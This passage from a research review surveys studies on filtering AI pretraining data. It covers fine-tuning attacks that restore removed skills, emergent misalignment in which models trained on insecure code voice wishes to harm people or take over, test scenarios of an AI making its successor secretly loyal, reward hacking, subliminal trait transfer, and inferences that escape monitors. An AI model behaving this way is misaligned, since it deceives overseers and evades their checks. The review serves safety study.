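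Giving a filtered model the missing information in its prompt is far easier than fine-tuning it. Models were asked 1,000 questions based on summaries of research papers, with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when they had the summary. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking interfered with the models' use of information in the prompt, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together.

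O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can search for the passage can also read it. The argument is stronger for single facts than for tasks that require combining dozens of sources, where a capable model could save a person a lot of work. They also think this weakness could be useful when a company runs the model on its own servers. The company could filter the model's training data, then connect the model to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users.

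### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A single sentence in an otherwise harmless document can contain dangerous information, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short quotations in English web pages. A filter that removes whole documents has to delete a lot of useful text to catch every fragment. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the fragments.

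The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. These models were too small to do anything dangerous, so medical knowledge served as a stand-in for dangerous skills. The researchers tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

Labeling individual tokens is difficult because a word such as "virus" may concern disease or computers. Rathi and Radford started with a tool that breaks down the internal activity of an existing language model into thousands of features, each with a short description. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one. Labeling the whole training set this way would have taken too much computation, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier, which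 reads the text on both sides of each token.

Training can then handle medical tokens in two ways. Loss masking leaves them in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal masks the loss too, and replaces the tokens with a placeholder so the model never sees them. Removal had the stronger effect.

Across a range of thresholds, token filtering reduced performance in biology less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medicine. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. With token filtering, they also did slightly worse on biology, but not on other subjects. When asked health questions in ordinary language, these models often gave fluent but nonsensical answers, such as that bone cysts are a kind of bacteria.

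The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can lower the threshold to remove more text. This catches nearly all the medical tokens but only some of the biology, and a large enough model can relearn the biology from what remains. More aggressive filtering also lowered performance on everything else.

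### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

In Rathi and Radford's best-known result, token removal made training 7,000 times less efficient at teaching medicine, while document filtering made it about 30 times less efficient. Both figures are for the 1.8-billion-parameter models and come from comparing losses. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts each next token, so a lower loss usually means the model knows more about the subject.

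The calculation starts with unfiltered models of several sizes. Each gives one point on a graph of medical loss against training computation, and the researchers connect the points on logarithmic scales. They then take a filtered model, find its medical loss on this line, and read off how much computation an unfiltered model would need for the same loss. If the filtered model used computation C and the unfiltered one would need C₀, then

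slowdown = C / C₀

A 7,000-fold slowdown means an unfiltered model could reach the same medical loss with 1/7,000 of the computation. In this training recipe, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. With document filtering, it does as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million.

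The slowdown grew with model size because the two kinds of model improve at different rates. Suppose medical loss falls as A × C⁻ᵃ without a filter and as B × C⁻ᵇ with one. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown = (B/A)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a)

If filtered and unfiltered models improve at the same rate, b = a and the slowdown is the same at every size. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models improve more slowly on medicine, so b is smaller than a and the slowdown keeps growing. If the filter halved the rate, for example, 100 times as much computation would make the slowdown ten times as large. This makes sense because a bigger training run gives an unfiltered model more medical text to learn from, while a filtered model gets only what the filter missed.

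The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the trend because it probably depends on extending the line past the smallest model. From 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, computation rises by a factor of only about 900, and an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters would be smaller than any in that range.

A large slowdown also doesn't mean the subject is hard to learn later. In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning attacks, larger filtered models needed a smaller fraction of their original training to catch up with unfiltered ones. Token removal was still much harder to undo than RMU, a method meant to erase knowledge from a finished model by disrupting its internal representation of the subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

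### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A filtered model can still be trained to refuse questions about the subject that was filtered out. Rathi and Radford taught their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. But the model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

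The researchers suggest that the model with token removal only has to distinguish words it has practiced from words it has not. This restores some of the avoidance that pessimism gives a robot, but only after separate training. The avoidance is also imprecise. Filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily use it to allow questions about the brain and refuse questions about infections.

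### Training against the removed text

The deleted documents can also serve as examples of what a model should not learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical documents from a training set, about 20% of all tokens, and kept the most medical quarter of these. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the documents they had kept, so that the model predicted them less well. A safe-only dataset lacks information about the danger, and these steps supply it, as did the artificial violations that Xue and colleagues gave their robots.

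Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it could predict unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took. For the RMU column, they applied RMU to the model with document filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
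| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER needed more than 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. Its loss on general text was almost the same as an unfiltered model's, but it did somewhat worse on questions about biology and other subjects. The advantage over filtering grew with model size. However, these models are small, and Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest one.

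The table shows that it takes very little text to undo these methods. For the largest model, undoing document filtering took 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, and this number did not rise with model size. Even DETER was undone after two million tokens, or 0.01% of the text the model had already been trained on.

These numbers seem to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted 300 million tokens. The two studies used different subjects, models and tests. Glarou and Jaggi's count stops when a model predicts medical papers well, which a model can get better at quickly by picking up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts, which probably take much longer to learn. Glarou and Jaggi also tracked performance on medical questions during longer attacks on their two largest models. DETER kept its advantage over document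 filtering to the end but lost its advantage over token filtering. The 20-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take someone to restore a useful skill.

A model's performance before an attack is also a poor guide to how easily fine-tuning can restore a skill. At the largest size, RMU reduced performance on medical questions more than DETER did, yet fine-tuning reversed the effect with about a fourteenth as much text as it needed for DETER. In another experiment, Glarou and Jaggi let the ordinary and reversed steps share the running averages that control the size and direction of each update. The model's medical loss at the end of training was far higher than with separate averages, but nearly all of the difference vanished in the first few steps of fine-tuning. Developers therefore have to try to undo a filter to find out whether it works on an open-weight model.

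### What is known about the largest models

The models in these experiments are hundreds of times smaller than the largest open-weight models. Developers have also disclosed little about their own filtering. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found several companies that mentioned removing harmful text before training, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result.

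Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text, and leaves filters for particular harms to future models. The report has a section on filtering for safety, but it doesn't describe removing text about weapons. On a test of practical virology that excludes openly hazardous material, Beam scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Reflection still rates the risk from Beam as limited, because it judges the model against other open-weight models, several of which had similar scores.

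*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the most informative result from a very large model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the new model's training and compared it with a version that kept the material. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

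| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept more than four fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3, so filtering reduced the gain in this skill without preventing it. Moonshot only wanted to avoid releasing an open model that exceeds the most advanced existing hacking ability, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026).

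This was not a clean test of pretraining data filtering, because Moonshot made its cuts after the main pretraining, in mid-training and in the tasks it used for reinforcement learning. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The new model therefore started with whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security from its original text. The result is better evidence about withholding further practice than about a model that never learned the subject.

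Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best on precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, and less well on conduct, such as abusive language. Finding and exploiting a software flaw takes some specialized knowledge, but also general skill at reading and writing code, which Baptista reports that Moonshot deliberately kept. A filter that removed enough code to prevent hacking would probably ruin the model's ability to program. Filtering against any dangerous task that relies mainly on ordinary skills could likewise damage those skills.

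Results from small models may also not hold for large ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses or from a few examples in its prompt, and it might infer some omitted facts from related ones. Labeling could also become harder, because a company building the most capable model has no stronger model to label the text. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the models that labeled the text were far more capable than the models trained on it.

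## Does filtering out bad behavior produce good behavior?

Filtering pretraining text can limit a model's skills, at least in small models, but bad conduct is harder to filter out. Growing a dangerous virus is a skill that depends on specific information, which a developer can try to keep out of a model. Lying requires no such information because it is a matter of conduct, or how a model uses its general abilities. A model that can describe a used car accurately and guess what a buyer wants to hear can already lie about the car.

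Filtering out bad behavior doesn't ensure good behavior, partly because examples of bad behavior are mixed in with useful text. Deception appears in novels, court reports, history books and advice on avoiding fraud, and a model that had read none of these would understand people poorly. Filtering also doesn't determine what the model does instead. A model that lacks a formula fails to produce it, which is what the developer wanted. But a model asked about its own mistake has to give some answer, and deleting every example of lying doesn't guarantee that the answer is honest.

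### Describing well-behaved AI

Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model may draw on these descriptions when it later acts as an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data.

Each of the four models was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary text. For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI, along with unfavorable mentions of other intelligent machines and creatures, such as the computer HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with more of the remaining text. The other two models were trained on ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of artificial news stories, research papers, fiction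 and similar documents. These documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the questions, and the artificial documents covered situations like those. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

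| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples lowered the rate by 36 and 34 points on the two sets of questions, compared with 14 and 18 points for filtering. Combining the two methods worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

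A model that guessed would choose the bad option half the time, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a weak preference for good conduct. Adding stories about bad AI raised the rate of bad choices to half on one set of questions and made no difference on the other. The filter also removed favorable descriptions of AI, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the unfavorable ones.

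Tice and colleagues point out that in many of their good examples, the AI considers a harmful action and then rejects it. The filtered model was trained on almost no examples of AI systems facing such a choice. The good examples therefore worked partly because they showed the AI considering harm, which a filter for bad conduct might well have deleted.

The low rate on the textbook questions shows that the models hadn't merely memorized answers. But one language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so this is a modest test of generalization. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts a related result, in which models reward hacked more after training on documents stating that language models often do so, and less after training on documents stating the opposite.

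### How much survives later training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training. The models first learned to imitate answers in 2.15 million conversations, then learned from 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. It scored about four points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

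The later training focused on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, but the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking. Training aimed directly at deception might have closed more of the gap. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning for reasoning, which is now a standard stage in training leading models.

Good examples provided most of their benefit even when they were added late. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining, with about a tenth as many artificial tokens, ended up two points worse after the later stages than one trained on them from the start. A developer could therefore train a finished base model on such documents. This is a form of midtraining, which comes between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant.

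*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect can be easy to override. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted both motives. In test cases where the motives conflicted, the largest model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the largest model that had read about choosing the cheapest crew did so 92% of the time.

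The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The original examples were consistent with both motives, so each model's motive had depended on the documents it read earlier. A few examples that fit only the opposite motive outweighed those documents. In conversation, the altered charter model still explained and endorsed the charter about as well as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

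Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the later training never demonstrated. The examples required only five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. A smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the charter documents described those two clauses without showing anyone applying them. Describing good conduct helps but only partly replaces demonstrations.

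Results from AI companies are mixed too. Baines and colleagues cite a March 2026 OpenAI study in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training, and a May 2026 Anthropic study in which they could persist through reinforcement learning. In their own experiments, switching from imitation to reinforcement learning without written reasoning reduced the charter model's advantage from 34 points to 8.

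### The case for keeping bad examples

After the later training in Tice's experiment, the model that had read extra stories about bad AI chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to train away.

They take the idea from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), in which Li, Chen and colleagues studied toxic language, such as insults and slurs. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then applied several methods for reducing toxicity. The table shows the average toxicity of each model's output on one of their two tests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

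| Method applied after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but every method of reducing toxicity worked better on it. In steering, the most effective method, the researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and push the activity the other way while the model writes.

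Li, Chen and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds to a direction, and a network usually has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the direction of concept i, with length 1. For N concepts in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)). With 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, this is 0.43. In a toy network of that size, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and adding examples of them reduced the difference. If toxicity shares its direction with something useful, pushing against it damages both.

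With more than 10% 4chan text, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. Strong steering also made the 4chan model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, so it is fairer to compare steering strengths that do similar damage. Medium steering of the 4chan model did slightly less damage than strong steering of the clean model. It left toxicity much lower on the test in the table (8.2 versus 19.8) but slightly higher on the other test (14.3 versus 13.3).

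Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, studied a different behavior, complying with harmful requests. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on several versions of it. All the models then learned to refuse nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary math problems, which weakened the refusals. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

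| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| All of it | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Moderately harmful text rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the worst text | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons about why such acts are wrong | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think it never learned to recognize harmful material, much as robots trained only on recordings of safe behavior could not tell where the danger was. The five-point difference is small, and it could also be because the safest text was less varied. Still, the larger gains in safety came from adding material about harm.

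The two studies support different ways of handling harmful text. Li, Chen and colleagues kept raw abusive text, while Maini and colleagues replaced harmful text with explanations and refusals. A developer could accept Maini's result and still remove every original example of bad behavior, as long as the data still includes a description of what was removed.

### When to introduce the material

Maini's team altered the text from the first step of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of rewritten text and refusals but varied when training on them began. The models trained on only safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of 600 billion tokens, and the altered material was added to the mixture after that.

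When the models generated text in the ordinary way after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text from the start was the least safe. The safest models began safe-only training 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. After fine-tuning on math problems, starting at about 20% worked best.

The best time to start depended on how the model generated its answers. Some experiments marked harmful training text with a special warning tag. When the model writes an answer, a method called SafeBeam considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of training usually worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag means. But when attackers searched for strings of text that would make the model comply, SafeBeam resisted these attacks better if the start came 20% or 60% of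 the way through training.

A model that starts training on the altered material later also gets less of it, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. Quantity alone can't explain the results, because the models trained on the material from the beginning got the most of it and were not always the safest. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn only shallow rules about safety if it is trained on them before it has learned ordinary language, but they didn't test this.

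### Safe facts that combine into unsafe answers

A model can also work out bad conduct from harmless parts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, demonstrated this in an invented medical world where they controlled every fact. Each drug, or pair of drugs, leads to an outcome such as lower blood pressure or heart failure. The training text can describe an outcome in two directions:

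- From drug to outcome, such as "drug B leads to heart failure". This is acceptable even for dangerous outcomes, because patients need to know about side effects.
- From outcome to drug, such as "heart failure can be caused by drug B". This is acceptable only for good outcomes, because otherwise it tells a poisoner what to use.

The researchers removed every statement that gave a dangerous outcome first and then a drug that causes it. They trained a small model on the rest and taught it to refuse harmful requests. The model refused direct requests, but when an attacker supplied the first word of its answer, in 30.6% of cases it named a drug that would cause the harm. After fine-tuning on a harmless task, the rate was 43.2%. The model could combine its knowledge of which drugs were dangerous with the ability to reverse a statement, which it had learned from the safe outcomes.

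Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings was worse, with rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing all mention of dangerous outcomes brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

Li, Tang and colleagues got better results by keeping the text that filtering would remove and inserting frequent safety labels into it. In their method for real web text, a separate classifier labels each passage of up to about 100 words as safe or unsafe, and an unsafe label ends the document. The model learns to produce these labels as it writes and to stop after an unsafe one. In the medical world, this reduced the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75% accuracy on safe questions. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained this way on real web text, also resisted attacks better than a model from Maini's project. Information about which drugs are dangerous remains in the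 model, so the protection depends on the model still checking its output after any further training.

### Why a filtered model can still learn to refuse

The evidence for keeping bad examples seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment, in which removing medical tokens from pretraining helped a model learn to refuse health questions. They point out that toxic text mostly uses words the model has seen in innocent contexts, so the model can't recognize it by its unfamiliar words, as it can with medical text.

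The difference between knowledge and conduct fits this explanation, but it isn't enough by itself. The document-filtered model refused far less selectively, although the subject was still medicine, probably because the remaining documents still contained medical words. So how completely the filter removes the subject's vocabulary also seems to matter.

The invented medical world provides a cleaner test, because Li, Tang and colleagues filtered it in both ways and kept the model and the attacks the same. When they deleted only the harmful answers, the data still contained the knowledge needed to produce them, and attacks often succeeded. Attacks almost always failed when they removed that knowledge by deleting all mention of dangerous outcomes. This is good evidence that filtering out knowledge works better than filtering out examples of bad conduct, although it comes from a very small model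 in an artificial world.

The studies of real text also measured safety at different points. In Maini's experiments, every model refused well right after refusal training, and the weakness of safe-only text appeared only after the models were fine-tuned on math problems. Rathi and Radford tested refusals without that fine-tuning. A proper comparison would require fine-tuning Rathi and Radford's filtered model on math and then asking it the health questions again.

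### When insecure code changes everything else

Fine-tuning can cause bad behavior that appears nowhere in the fine-tuning data. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, including answers that expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. A model trained in the same way on secure code did not. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. A filter for threats or violence would have removed none of the insecure code from the training data.

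How common the effect is depends on the questions. In the original study, about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had picked because they gave interesting results, but only 6% were on 48 questions chosen in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026). Studies usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence; the coherence threshold excludes gibberish (*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

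Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then had it complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned in both runs. Three others did in one run.

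However, training on insecure code is a weak way to induce misalignment in smaller models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, trained models on narrow text datasets instead. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time, compared with 6% for a coding model of the same size trained on insecure code. The code-trained model also gave incoherent answers a third of the time, which the text-trained models almost never did. Counting only models trained on code would therefore understate the risk.

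One explanation comes from the persona selection model, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarizes. According to this view, a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. Suppose a model gives a well-meaning assistant a probability of 99% and a malicious one 1%. If the well-meaning assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time, the probability of the malicious one rises to

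(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

after one insecure answer, and to 96% after two. The malicious character brings its other habits with it, including ones the new data never show.

Other evidence is consistent with this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterward. Inoculation prompting adds context that explains the bad behavior in the training examples, so the behavior is weaker evidence about the assistant's character. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, it reduced misalignment in one model from about 20% to 3%, although targeted prompts could still bring much of it back.

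The idea that the model simply infers a character from its examples fits the timing less well, because its other conduct should then change early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared late, after the models had mostly learned the coding task. In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 without becoming measurably misaligned. By stopping training early, they avoided misalignment in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Developers can stop early without knowing which data are responsible, but they have to test the model's general conduct during training.

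Other results make exact rates hard to trust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the answers were similar in length, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of bad behavior could behave badly in very different ways.

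Good examples during pretraining don't solve the problem either. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### Traits that pass through a filter

Insecure code is at least recognizably bad, and a careful filter could remove it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case where a reader would see nothing wrong with the data at all. They called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the procedure:

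1. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter deletes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favorite animal.

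The student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in a small Qwen model. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Cloud and colleagues also showed that misalignment can pass from teacher to student.

The numbers carry the trait because the teacher's preference slightly changes which digits it picks. Nief and colleagues cite work showing that the effect disappears if the student doesn't train on the digits where a model with the preference and one without it would choose differently. Learning to predict those digits changes the student's network in a way that can also make it prefer cats. This works most consistently when teacher and student start from the same model, because their networks then link digits and animals in similar ways. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites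 a study in which traits also passed between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect in open models depends heavily on the training method. Like Cloud and colleagues, they used LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition to it. A setting called the rank determines the addition's size. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, an addition of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. The untrained Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After it learned from a teacher model that favored wolves, the figure was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole network.

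The effect also depended on the standard instruction that precedes each conversation. The rank-32 student had trained with Qwen's standard instruction, and without it the rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on a trait. They couldn't check whether this also applies to the GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning.

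Even a fragile effect is a problem for filtering, because the filter in this experiment worked perfectly and the trait still got through. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that ordinary checks of the data would miss the signal because it is unrelated to the data's meaning. They propose examining how the data would change a network. In their experiments, the changes that subliminal data would cause were correlated with the direction they had used to give the teacher its trait. This could help a developer check for a suspected trait, but it is less useful for finding an unknown one.

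The origin of model-written training text therefore matters as well as its content. Tice and colleagues used six models from other developers to write their documents about AI, and Maini and colleagues used a Llama model to rewrite harmful text. Traits pass most consistently between models with the same origin, so using an unrelated model to write the text should reduce the risk. A company that trains a new model on text from its own earlier models has less protection, and would need to test the new model for their faults even if every document looks harmless.

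## Can a more capable model get past gaps in its data?

Removing a fact or a behavior from training data usually leaves behind related facts or the simpler behaviors that make it up. A capable model might infer the missing fact from the related ones, or combine the simpler behaviors into the missing one when later training rewards it. Most of the evidence for either comes from puzzles and from models much smaller or older than the leading ones, so it is a better guide to what can happen than to how often it happens.

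### Learning from leftovers

Sometimes the gap is smaller than the designer thinks. OpenAI removed non-English pages from GPT-2's training text in 2019, but found about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes. The French was in stray quotations, some of them next to a translation, and GPT-2 learned enough from them to translate French into English, though poorly.

GPT-2 learned French from French text in its training data. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could learn a fact that is not stated in any of its training documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the distances between well-known cities and five places with made-up names, such as "City 50337". One distance places the hidden location on a circle around a known city. A second distance leaves at most two possible points, and a third usually determines which is correct.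 The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so no single example revealed much about the location.

When asked directly what city the made-up name stood for, the models gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56% of the time, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred. In a multiple-choice test where the other options were foods from neighboring countries, they gave a typical food of the right country a probability of 57%.

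This is out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from facts that are spread across the training data but are not in the prompt. The table shows all five tasks.

| Task | One training example | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance from a hidden city to a known one | The city | Named it 56% of the time |
| Coins | One flip of a coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but better than guessing |
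| Functions | One input and output | The formula | Stated most of the simple formulas but struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Both formulas | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether the sum of some hidden bits is odd | Each bit | Gave the right value a probability of 80% |

The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips at 90% confidence. The models trained on the two coins differed in the probability they gave to 80%, and this difference was enough to identify which coin a model was trained on for 22 of 24 models.

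Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 training examples in the prompt instead of training on them, and GPT-3.5 did worse on every task. They conclude that the models probably worked out the hidden values during training, not when answering. This is a problem for anyone monitoring a model, because the inference never appears in writing.

### Why some inferences fail

Models did much worse on a simpler kind of inference. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on facts about invented people. For example, the model learned that one person was born in 2000 and that a second was born in the same year. When asked for the second person's year of birth, it was right 5% of the time, the same as guessing among the 20 possible years. With both facts in the prompt, it was always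 right. On five similar tasks, accuracy was also close to chance without the facts in the prompt, and between 85% and 100% with them. Putting the two facts next to each other in the training text hardly helped.

The results probably differ because the two kinds of training encourage different things. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris reduces the error on every distance in the training data, so training pushes the network toward representing that fact. Working out the second person's birth year doesn't help the model predict anything it is trained on. If this explanation is right, filtering is least able to hide facts that would help a model predict much of the remaining text, so it would hide a law of chemistry less well than a password.

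Training the Llama model to write out the relevant facts before answering improved its results at comparing two birth years, but not at recalling a relation between two people. Today's reasoning models write long chains of thought, which lets them bring trained facts into the prompt and combine them there. This makes inference easier, but it also lets a monitor read what they write.

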